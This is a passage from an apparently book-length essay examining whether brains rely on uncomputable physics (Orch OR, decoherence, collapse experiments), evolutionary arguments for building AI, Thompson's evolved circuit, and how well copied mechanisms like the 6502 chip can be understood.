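If a molecule bounces off a particle that is in two places at once, the molecule's new path depends on the particle's position, so the molecule carries away a record of that position. The particle then behaves as if it had been in just one of the places. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is why engineers isolate quantum computers so carefully and run many of them close to absolute zero.

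Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have these ions on both sides of the membrane at once, and collisions with other ions or with water would end this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink, an electrical disturbance that carries a charge of nearly a thousand electrons along the tube. If the kink were in two well-separated places at once, the electric force from a single nearby ion would end the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

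In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had refuted a theory nobody held. They agreed that a neuron doesn't both fire and not fire at once, but said Orch OR doesn't require that and doesn't involve travelling kinks. In Orch OR, the two states of a tubulin molecule differ in position by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less than Tegmark had assumed. They put this distance into his formula, treated tubulin as a molecule with positive and negative ends rather than as a bare charge, and accounted for water weakening electric forces. They also estimated the effect of a protein gel that might shield the microtubules.

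| Superposition | Estimated duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Tubulin, recalculated for Orch OR | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Tubulin shielded by gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| *For comparison: brain processes in thought* | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

Hagan and colleagues also noticed that Tegmark's formula gives superpositions shorter lifetimes as the temperature falls, the opposite of what physicists observe. This is a good objection to the formula, but it applies equally to their own version.

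Most of the extra time in the recalculation comes from the tiny distance that the nuclei move. But Hameroff and Penrose say that the nuclei move because electrons in the tubulin shift by about a nanometre, hundreds of thousands of times as far. The electrons' charge would affect a nearby ion, so the larger distance seems to be the relevant one. They now prefer a version in which the two states differ in the direction of the electrons' spin, a magnetic property. This difference might disturb the ions less, but the theory requires mass to move, and they acknowledge that it is less clear how far the nuclei would move in this version.

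The recalculation also uses the electrical properties of one tubulin molecule, but the theory puts 20 billion of them in a single superposition. Anything that reveals the state of one molecule reveals the state of all.

Hameroff and Penrose have suggested a way to manage with much less time. Two vibrations with slightly different frequencies produce a slow beat, as two badly tuned guitar strings do. Vibrations of 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second would beat 40 times a second, so the collapses could take perhaps 10⁻⁸ seconds. But faster collapse requires a larger E, and they estimate that about a billion neurons, or 1% of the brain, would have to take part. Keeping that many neurons in one quantum state, even briefly, doesn't sound any easier.

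Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, also found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, although they thought Tegmark was wrong to reject quantum theories of the brain altogether. All of these figures are calculations that depend heavily on assumptions about tubulin. They make the theory look very unlikely but don't quite rule it out.

### Looking for collapse underground

According to Diósi's equation, random fluctuations constantly jostle every particle of matter. Charged particles give off radiation when jostled, so even a lump of metal should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays. Physicists have tested this prediction in underground laboratories, where rock blocks most cosmic rays.

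The amount of radiation depends on R₀, the distance over which physicists assume each nucleus's mass is spread. A smaller R₀ means more radiation, but R₀ can't be zero, because E would then be infinite and collapse would be instantaneous. Following Penrose, physicists can set R₀ to the distance over which a nucleus is naturally spread out in the material, about 5 picometres (trillionths of a metre) in cold germanium.

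In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026), Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues look back at a test they reported in 2021. They ran a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy for about 62 days. They expected 506 events from ordinary radioactivity in the energy range they studied and counted 576, which they did not regard as convincing evidence of collapse. With R₀ at 5 picometres, their formula predicts about 144,000 extra events. Two other experiments have since pushed the lower limit on R₀ further up:

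| Experiment | Material | R₀ must be greater than |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso (2021) | germanium | 54 picometres |
| Majorana (2022, later corrected) | germanium | about 87 picometres |
| XENONnT (2026) | liquid xenon | 450 picometres |

This is strong evidence against the combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's value of R₀. The experiment doesn't test Penrose's own formula, τ ≈ ħ/E, because that formula alone doesn't predict any radiation and Penrose never gave an equation for how collapse happens. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, stress that people often overlook this when they say the experiment refuted gravity-related collapse.

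A direct test would put a small object into a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts. Hameroff and Penrose suggest holding a crystal cube 10 micrometres wide in a superposition of two positions, about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, for seconds or minutes. In 1995 Penrose told Patel that such experiments were only a little beyond what physicists could do, but nobody has yet managed one. Even if the superposition collapsed at the predicted time, gravity might not be the cause. According to *Models of Wave-function Collapse, Underlying Theories, and Experimental Tests* (2012), it was not clear that any experimental result would distinguish gravity from other proposed causes of spontaneous collapse.

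The spread of the nuclei also creates a problem for Orch OR that doesn't depend on Diósi's equation. Hameroff and Penrose got their figure of 20 billion tubulin molecules by treating each carbon nucleus as a compact ball. If its mass is spread over 5 picometres, about 2,000 times the ball's radius, a shift of a few thousandths of a picometre hardly changes where the mass is. By a rough calculation, this makes E billions of times smaller. A collapse in 25 milliseconds would then need something like all the tubulin in the brain, or more. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that they are very uncertain how much to spread out the nuclei, but the difference may be enough to rule out the theory in its present form.

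### Microtubules and anaesthetics

Hameroff and Penrose rely heavily on experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, who passed alternating current through single microtubules. Microtubules are normally good insulators, but at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 million cycles a second, they conducted far better. Longer microtubules also conducted better than shorter ones. Hameroff and Penrose see these results as clear evidence of quantum states at body temperature. They also cite a resonance at 10,000 cycles a second as evidence that these states last 10⁻⁴ seconds, but 10⁻⁴ seconds is just the length of one cycle at that frequency. Resonance alone isn't evidence of superposition, since ordinary objects such as tuning forks also respond strongly to particular frequencies.

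In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy from ultraviolet light spread about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, and that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that groups of molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, which they attributed to superradiance, a quantum effect. These results make it more plausible that microtubules have interesting quantum properties. But Orch OR requires a superposition that extends across thousands of neurons, while 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin molecule and the light fades within nanoseconds.

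Anaesthetics interest supporters of the theory because they remove consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues. In 2024 the neuroscientist Michael Wiest and his colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to isoflurane. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright. Wiest argued in 2025 that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules and that a quantum state in microtubules could explain why experience is unified. He also cited a brain-scanning study in which researchers inferred that they had detected quantum entanglement (a link between particles that share a single quantum state) in living people.

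The rat experiment is reasonable evidence that microtubules affect anaesthesia. But neurons use microtubules to transport supplies and maintain their connections, so a drug that stabilises them could change how a brain responds to a gas without any quantum effect. There is also strong evidence that some anaesthetics act elsewhere. Mice with one altered amino acid in a receptor for GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons, are much less sensitive to etomidate, although the change does not alter their microtubules. The scanning study detected an unexpected signal rather than entanglement itself, so its conclusion depends on ruling out every ordinary cause of that signal.

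An older exchange had the same weakness. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that people who take colchicine for gout stay conscious, even though the drug disrupts microtubules. Penrose and Hameroff answered that colchicine doesn't reach the brain from the bloodstream, and that animals become severely impaired when researchers put it there directly. This supports the claim that brains need working microtubules, but it doesn't show that microtubules have the special role Penrose and Hameroff give them, since brains also need a working blood supply.

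### Firing and evolution

Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from animal brains as evidence that something in the cell influences firing. In these recordings, the voltage at which neurons fired varied more than the standard equations seemed to allow. In 2007 David McCormick and colleagues offered an ordinary explanation. A pulse starts some way along the neuron's output fibre and spreads back to the cell body, where researchers usually record it, which makes the firing threshold look more variable than it is.

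Hameroff and Penrose also suggest how the ability might have evolved. In their account, early microtubules did useful quantum computing without reaching the point of collapse, and natural selection then favoured better isolation. A worm with about 300 neurons might have had enough tubulin for a collapse in just under a minute. But even the most favourable estimate of how long shielded microtubules stay coherent is a tenth of a second, so the worm would have needed far better isolation than anyone has proposed for a human brain. The early stages involve only standard quantum theory, so they are computable. They might explain why animals have quantum computers in their cells, but not how collapse came to follow an uncomputable law.

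### What would show that collapse is uncomputable

Hameroff and Penrose do not state the law by which collapse would select outcomes. They write that collapse "could act to select specific states" according to new, non-computational physics, and they treat the timing of each collapse as random. They also review twenty of the theory's predictions, which were first published in 1998 and cover subjects such as drugs, vibrations in microtubules, connections between neurons and the formula ħ/E. Testing these predictions would not show whether the outcomes are computable. The research that Penrose recommended to Patel in 1995 didn't include a test of computability either.

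A test for non-computable collapse is difficult to design. Suppose physicists prepared the same isolated superposition a thousand times and recorded whether each collapse went left or right. If it went left more often than standard quantum theory predicts, the theory would be wrong, but a program could easily reproduce a fixed bias. A repeating pattern would also be computable. If the physicists found no pattern, the results would look random, and failing to predict them would not show that collapse is non-computable, because nobody can predict coin tosses either.

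A test would require a proposed law that specifies which uncomputable function the outcomes follow. For example, the collapse might go left if a particular program halts and right if it runs forever, with some feature of the superposition encoding the program. Physicists could test the law on 100 programs for which mathematicians already knew the answer. If the outcomes were fair coin tosses, the chance of the law predicting all 100 correctly would be less than one in 10³⁰. Continued success on new and harder programs would be very strong evidence for the law, though not proof.

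Physicists have already recorded vast numbers of quantum measurements, and the results fit the standard probabilities. Penrose can reply that in those experiments the surroundings triggered the collapse and hid any other influence. On his theory, the effect should appear only in an object massive enough to collapse by itself and isolated enough to do so. The cube he and Hameroff describe would be such an object. Experimenters who put one into a superposition could record which way it collapsed and how long it took, but they couldn't use the results to test for uncomputability until someone proposed a law to compare them with.

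## What an unplanned origin shows about what engineers can build

Natural selection produced brains without any theory of physics. If brains rely on an uncomputable process, they came to use it long before anyone could ask what its law was. Chalmers offered an argument from this lack of foresight alongside his argument from emulation:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce artificial intelligence before long.
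3. So there will be artificial intelligence before long, unless something prevents it.

The second step rests on a comparison between evolution, which had no intelligence or forethought, and people, who have some of both and so should be able to do the same job much faster. Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, pointing out that birds, bats and insects flew long before engineers achieved heavier-than-air flight.

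Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument from evolution. Someone could deny that evolution produced intelligence, or claim that it needed help from a higher intelligence or another nonmechanical process, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers answers by rewording the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must reject that premise. This makes the disagreement clearer, but it doesn't rule out extraordinary luck.

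The argument has no premise about computers, so if natural selection made a brain that no Turing machine can match, the same reasoning suggests that people could make one too.

### Two ways to use evolution's example

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments that people draw from evolution. The first is that if a blind process solved a problem, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by their own methods. The second is that engineers could repeat the process with a genetic algorithm, a program that tests a population of designs and makes each new generation from altered copies of the better ones.

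Repeating the process would take a great deal of computing, because selection had so many animals and so much time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any moment have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of activity. Simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would take 10³⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶, and today's are at least a hundred times faster but still far too slow.

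Engineers wouldn't need to evolve digestion or an immune system, and they could reward intelligence directly, which nature seldom does. Shulman and Bostrom say that such shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good way to tell which. A good laptop would be enough if the factor were 10²⁵, but no foreseeable computer would be if it were 10⁵.

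If the brain is a non-Turing system, simulated evolution on an ordinary computer could not produce such a brain, however powerful the computer, because everything that evolves there is a program. Engineers would have to evolve physical devices instead and test them in the real world.

### Why every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded

Both arguments assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. Its evolution on Earth doesn't prove this, because any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never does.

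Imagine two universes, each with a million planets that have life.

| | Easy universe | Hard universe |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where intelligence evolves | 500,000 | 1 |
| Chance of finding it on a planet picked at random | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Civilisations that find it evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an astronomer thinks she is equally likely to be in either universe. If she sent a probe to a random planet with life and it found intelligence there, she could be almost certain that she was in the easy universe, because the discovery is 500,000 times as likely there. But she didn't pick her own planet at random. The lone civilisation in the hard universe would also see that evolution had produced intelligence on its planet, and its philosophers might well conclude that intelligence evolves easily.

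Philosophers disagree about what the astronomer should infer from her own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly chosen from all observers. Every observer in either universe comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so her existence is not evidence for either universe and the odds stay even. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers like her. If all civilisations are the same size, the easy universe has 500,000 times as many observers, so she should favour it by 500,000 to 1.

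The Self-Indication Assumption would protect the argument from evolution, but it has implausible consequences. Suppose the biological evidence favoured, by a trillion trillion to one, the view that intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this view is false. If she gives any chance at all to the idea that there are infinitely many observers like her, she should also be certain of it. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption. But it is hard to believe that anyone could learn so much about biology just by existing, and it seems safer to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption.

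### Octopuses and locks

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among the observers' own ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, are also intelligent. One called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

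People could have evolved without any clever octopuses or crows, so the existence of these animals is ordinary evidence that this much intelligence isn't very hard to evolve once animals have nervous systems. But it isn't evidence about anything that they and humans all inherited from the same worm. If neurons depended on a rare piece of luck, octopuses, crows and humans would all have benefited from it. Penrose looks for the uncomputable process in microtubules, which every animal has, so clever octopuses can't show whether such a process was easy or hard to evolve.

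The timing of evolution is also evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest takes 100 hours, so nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In the successful attempts, the hard locks all seem to take about equally long. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would have taken about a quarter of an hour, because any attempt in which it took much longer would have failed. The time left over is usually about as long as one hard lock took.

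The same reasoning applies to a planet. Call an evolutionary step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps, one after another, within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Humans appeared when Earth had used about four-fifths of its habitable period, with roughly a billion years to go. So among planets where all *n* steps are completed in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is about 0.8ⁿ:

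| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

If the model is right, there therefore cannot have been hundreds of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation doesn't limit how hard each step was, so a single step with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the dates.

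The physicist Brandon Carter used the dates to argue that intelligence is rare. Nobody knows whether it typically takes far less time to evolve than the lifetime of a star, about the same, or far more. If it took far less, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's history, and ours didn't. A typical time close to the sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably much longer and that Earth was lucky.

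Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution, but not severely. The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the argument, and without that assumption the support is mixed and perhaps moderate. This seems about right for their question of how hard it is to find a design for intelligence. Chalmers accepts that worries about luck and the complexity of evolutionary history are serious enough to make the argument from emulation the main one.

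Engineers who want to copy the brain have less reason to worry about how much luck its origin took, because they can examine billions of working brains and don't have to repeat that luck. Copying a working design can take far less time than finding one by chance. Even if intelligence evolved only on Earth, engineers might still be able to copy the brain, as long as the copy can work by the same means.

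### Whether selection could favour an uncomputable process

A mechanism spreads through a population if it does more to help its owners survive and reproduce than to hinder them, whether or not a Turing machine could simulate it. So if physics allowed an uncomputable process, and a small change in a cell could exploit it, natural selection could spread that change.

No animal could benefit from uncomputability as such, because an animal faces only finitely many problems in its life, and for any finite set of problems, some program gives the right answers. For natural selection to favor an uncomputable mechanism, the mechanism would have to solve those problems faster, more reliably or with fewer resources than computable mechanisms do. Its early, crude versions would also have to be useful.

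Penrose saw a related difficulty in the fact that our ancestors had no use for set theory. He answered that selection had favoured a general ability to understand. He also had wider doubts, writing in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that "there is still something mysterious about evolution", because things seem to organise themselves better than blind chance and selection should allow.

Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, objected that Penrose gave no new argument for these doubts. He also thought that Penrose had overlooked a simpler explanation of mathematical insight, and used chess to show what it was. Chess is a finite game, so a program could in principle play perfectly by tracing every possible continuation. No computer could do this in practice, because there are more branches than there are atoms in the universe. Dennett therefore considered the following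 argument about a very strong player:

1. The player is superb at achieving checkmate.
2. There is no practical algorithm that is guaranteed to achieve checkmate.
3. So the player's skill doesn't come from an algorithm.

The argument fails because the player may be a chess program. The program follows an algorithm for playing legal chess that uses fallible rules of thumb. It wins nearly all its games, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee a win. Dennett suggests that mathematicians' brains may similarly run algorithms for "trying to stay alive". As a by-product, these algorithms could be very good, though not infallible, at recognising mathematical truths.

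Penrose would reply that he means what mathematicians can establish in principle, once they have corrected their mistakes. But natural selection could act only on what our ancestors did in practice, and fallible methods would account for that. Since no ancestor ever needed an ability to go beyond every sound program, it would have to be a by-product on Penrose's account too. Both explanations therefore rely on a by-product, but Dennett's doesn't require new physics. This is a good reason to prefer Dennett's, though direct evidence of an uncomputable process in neurons would easily outweigh it.

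Dennett went further in a later book on Darwin. According to The New York Review of Books, the book's central thesis is that natural selection is an algorithmic process. Even if it is, the things it produces needn't be computable. Its rules may be as simple as copying, varying and keeping what works, but they act on living matter, which can use any physical process available to it. Chalmers relies on the same point when he answers Bringsjord that a computer with a robot arm could assemble something more powerful than itself. In a small-scale experiment from the 1990s, an ordinary program selected a device that worked by physics nobody had put into the program.

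### A circuit that no one designed

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes evolving a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified each cell's operation and connections.

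The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and allowed no parts outside the chip. Each cell on the chip reacts within a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times too fast for the job, and many people thought it couldn't be done.

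A desktop computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output for the two tones. It then kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by recombining strings, favoring the better ones, and altering an average of 2.7 digits in each.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
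|---|---|
| 0 | a constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the incoming wave |
| 650 | mostly steady for the low tone, still a copy of the wave for the high one |
| 1,400 | mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone |
| 2,800 | correct except for rapid flickering during the high tone |
| 3,500 | correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | no visible errors |

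The run went on to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on five-second tests. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so slight improvements did not raise the score. Evolution would have the same difficulty producing an uncomputable mechanism in a brain if the mechanism brought no benefit until it was complete.

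To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that he couldn't fix without making the circuit work worse. Some of them had no connected path to the output. Fixing most of these did only slight harm, such as causing an occasional unwanted pulse, but fixing one in the bottom right corner made the circuit work very badly. No other cell used that cell's result, though two working connections passed through it. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

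The chip's makers intended its cells to behave as logic gates, which are either on or off. The genetic algorithm contained no such rule, so the circuits could use everything the transistors did, including the in-between voltages that engineers try to avoid. Thompson explains that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Since that is impractical, engineers divide their designs into parts and restrict how the parts can affect one another. Planning therefore has a drawback, because it leaves out effects that nobody has predicted but that trial and error can still use.

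Researchers later worked out much of how the circuit operates. It responds to the length of each pulse in the incoming wave, which is half a millisecond for the low tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for the high one. Its loops of cells all settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second after a pulse begins, and the researchers could detect no activity in them until the pulse ended. Yet the correct answer appeared within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended. The unconnected cells lie along the path of signals whose timing was critical, and holding those cells in a fixed state changed the delays.

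The researchers couldn't determine how the chip kept track of a pulse's length while its loops were still. They guessed that an electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a version they built from separate chips ever told the tones apart. The simulation left out some physical effect that the circuit needed, so its failure doesn't mean that the circuit was uncomputable, and telling two tones apart is an easy task for a program. But if selection can make use of an unknown electrical effect in a few weeks, it could presumably have made use of stranger physics in hundreds of millions of years, provided the physics exists and small steps toward using it were useful.

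### Copying the plan and copying the function

Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's string of digits was unchanged, but its score fell by about 7%, because no two patches of silicon are quite alike. Its performance also fell on a second chip of the same model. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

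Engineers who follow a plan exactly may therefore fail to reproduce the original, if it depended on features missing from the plan. The roundworm's wiring diagram has been disappointing for a similar reason, because it omits signals that travel between neurons without direct connections. Someone who copied a human brain from its wiring alone might make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

The loss on the chip was easy to repair. Another member of the same population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and after 100 more generations there the best circuit was perfect again. A copied brain might also work badly at first and improve as it adjusted to its own parts, as a child's brain does when it learns.

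Brains should also be less sensitive than this circuit to the quirks of a particular piece of material. The circuit evolved on one patch of one chip, so nothing selected against a design that relied on that patch's quirks. Thompson planned to change this by testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. Evolution has already put brains through a similar test, because genes have to build a new brain in every generation, out of new molecules and in a body that gets ill and goes hungry. A design that worked in only one body would have died out with it. Whatever human brains depend on must therefore be common to billions of them, which is good evidence for the assumption that the brain's abilities don't rest on a feature that no second brain could share.

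The brain's unplanned origin is no evidence that its abilities would survive a change of material. All brains contain much the same proteins in much the same salty water, so a design that depended on these ingredients would have been at no disadvantage. Engineers who grow neurons keep the ingredients whether or not they know which ones matter, but those who build with other materials could lose an essential one, as the researchers did when they rebuilt the tone circuit from separate chips.

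## Whether a copied mechanism can be understood

Engineers who grow neurons can produce a working device with little idea of how it works. Turing (1950) considered the extreme case of rearing a complete person from a single skin cell, which he thought was probably possible. He wrote that this would deserve the highest praise, but that people would not be inclined to call it "constructing a thinking machine." Whether people could understand a brain they had copied depends partly on what counts as understanding.

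### Four kinds of understanding

People may claim to understand a device when they have achieved any of four things, and each can come without some of the others.

| Achievement | What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | say what the device will do next | Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses without knowing what caused them |
| Repair or alteration | fix the device or change it in a chosen way | Jenkin adjusted his governor without a theory of when it would fail |
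| Explanation | say how the parts produce what the device does | anyone can see why Watt's governor slows the engine, without being able to forecast its swings |
| Laws | state the rules that the device follows | a programmer can know every rule of a universal Turing machine, but not whether it will halt |

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) discusses several standards that scientists have proposed for understanding a system. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. A stricter standard is to describe a part's inputs and outputs so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio wanted an account at three levels: the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. This standard is the hardest to meet,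 and it is close to what most people mean when they ask how the brain works.

### What a copy makes possible

Copying a mechanism could help people understand it, because they can experiment on a copy as much as they like and make another if they ruin it. For example, they can start two copies in the same state, change one part in one of them, and see how the two then behave differently.

Engineers do something like this with chips whose designs they don't have. A group called Visual6502 studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 tiles. They traced 3,510 transistors with software and by eye, and worked out from the wiring where another 1,018 had to be. They already knew what a transistor does, so they could then write a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire and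 runs the original video games.

A copy of a brain that no Turing machine can match could not be a program, and it is harder to experiment this way on a copy that isn't software. Opening living tissue can destroy it, and nobody can restore it to exactly its earlier state. If the copy's abilities depended on an unknown quantum state, the no-cloning theorem would also rule out exact duplicates. A copy of a human brain might also be a person, and it would be wrong to take a person apart. Researchers could still compare many similar copies, as biologists do with mice.

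Even with unlimited copies, nobody could try every experiment, so investigators need some idea of what to look for. Disabling each of the 3,510 transistors on its own takes 3,510 runs, but disabling every pair would take about 6.2 million, and every group of three about 7.2 billion.

### Turing's Wager

Even a simple machine can be very hard to understand from its inputs and outputs alone. In the same 1950 paper, Turing said he had put a small program on the computer at Manchester. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the results for untried numbers, even in a thousand years.

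In 2017 Andrew Thwaites and three colleagues presented this as an argument against modelling the brain, and called it Turing's Wager:

1. It would take at least a thousand years to work out the calculations in Turing's program.
2. The calculations in a brain are far more complicated.
3. So it would take well over a thousand years to work out the calculations in a brain.

*Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) shows that Turing never argued this. He was answering people who said that humans can't be machines because no complete set of laws governs their behaviour. He had a program that followed exact rules, but nobody could discover those rules from its replies, so failing to find laws of human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. He had made the same point in Manchester in 1949, when the philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed that a machine can be fully specified and a mind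 can't. Nor was Turing pessimistic about modelling brains. In a letter from about 1947, he wrote that modelling them interested him more than the practical uses of the computer he was designing.

Copeland and Proudfoot also show that the argument is invalid. The program may have been a cipher, and people design ciphers to resist analysis. A brain could be far more complicated and still be easier to work out, because nobody designed it to be hard to analyze.

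They suggest that Turing's program may have imitated a machine like Tunny, which the German army used to encrypt messages in the Second World War. A ten-wheel version would work like this:

1. The operator types a letter, which the machine represents as five binary digits.
2. The wheels form two groups of five. Each wheel has pins around its rim, and the operator has set each pin to give either 1 or 0. Each group therefore supplies five digits.
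3. The machine adds the two groups' digits together and adds the result to the letter, without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If the wheels supply 00100 in total and the letter is 01101, the reply is 01001.
4. Every wheel turns one step, ready for the next letter.

The rule fits on one line, but the wheels have 403 pins in total, which an operator can set in more than 10¹²¹ ways. The wheels return to their starting positions only after about 7 quadrillion letters.

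Looking inside makes the problem easy. Suppose an investigator opens the machine and sees that two wheels, with 41 and 43 pins, supply the first digit. She types 00000 over and over, so that the replies show only what the wheels add. If *s*(*t*) is the first digit of reply number *t*, then

*s*(*t* + 84) = *s*(*t*) + *s*(*t* + 41) + *s*(*t* + 43)

again without carrying. This works because the first wheel repeats every 41 steps and the second every 43, so their contributions cancel. After 84 replies she can predict every later first digit, and similar formulas give her the other four. She doesn't need to know how a single pin is set.

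This also makes it unlikely that Turing's program was a plain Tunny, because someone who could choose the inputs might have guessed the design. Copeland and Proudfoot accept that he may have modified it.

Neuroscientists can look inside brains with microscopes and electrodes, so a limit on what people can learn from replies alone doesn't apply to them. But we have no reason to think evolution favored brains that are easy to understand, or brains that hide how they work. Thompson could look inside his tone circuit and disable any cell, yet researchers still couldn't fully explain how it worked.

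### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording tested how much complete access to a system helps researchers understand it. They used neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to analyse the simulated 6502, a chip whose workings engineers already know. They chose three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded its activity as each game started up.

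They began by disabling transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists learn from damage to brain tissue. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, and disabling the rest had no effect. The transistors that only one game needed do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, which that game happened to use during those few moments and the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them the *Donkey Kong* transistor.

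Their other methods gave similarly mixed results:

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several apparent types | the chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few strong relationships | the transistors they examined do not directly control brightness |
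| Comparing transistors with one another | most pairs seemed almost independent | activity across many transistors was strongly coordinated |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | rhythms like those in brains | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past to predict another's future | some real influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator | the accumulator's effect on the registers in one game |
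| Reducing all activity to six patterns | patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | how the chip processes information |

Students of electrical engineering learn a much more useful account. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that connect the registers, which hold numbers, to a unit that does arithmetic. It then stores the result and fetches the next instruction. None of the methods led Jonas and Kording to this account, although they had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor at once.

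The chip lacks the noise and the variety of cells that make brains hard to understand, so the result is a reason to doubt that understanding will follow from better data. But Jonas and Kording did not control which instructions the chip was carrying out, and they point out that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had. For example, an investigator could make the chip add chosen pairs of numbers and look for the transistors that switch whenever there is a digit to carry.

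She would first have to think of looking for an adder. The experiment is strong evidence that complete access isn't enough without good hypotheses. Engineers understand the chip very well, and Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than the chip, so the experiment doesn't show that the chip is beyond understanding. Nobody knows whether the brain contains anything as tidy as an adder.

### Neural networks that anyone can open

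Artificial neural networks are in one way a better test than a chip, because nobody planned their inner workings. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the network does its task well. Researchers who have the finished network can copy it perfectly, read every weight, change any of them and run it again from the same state.

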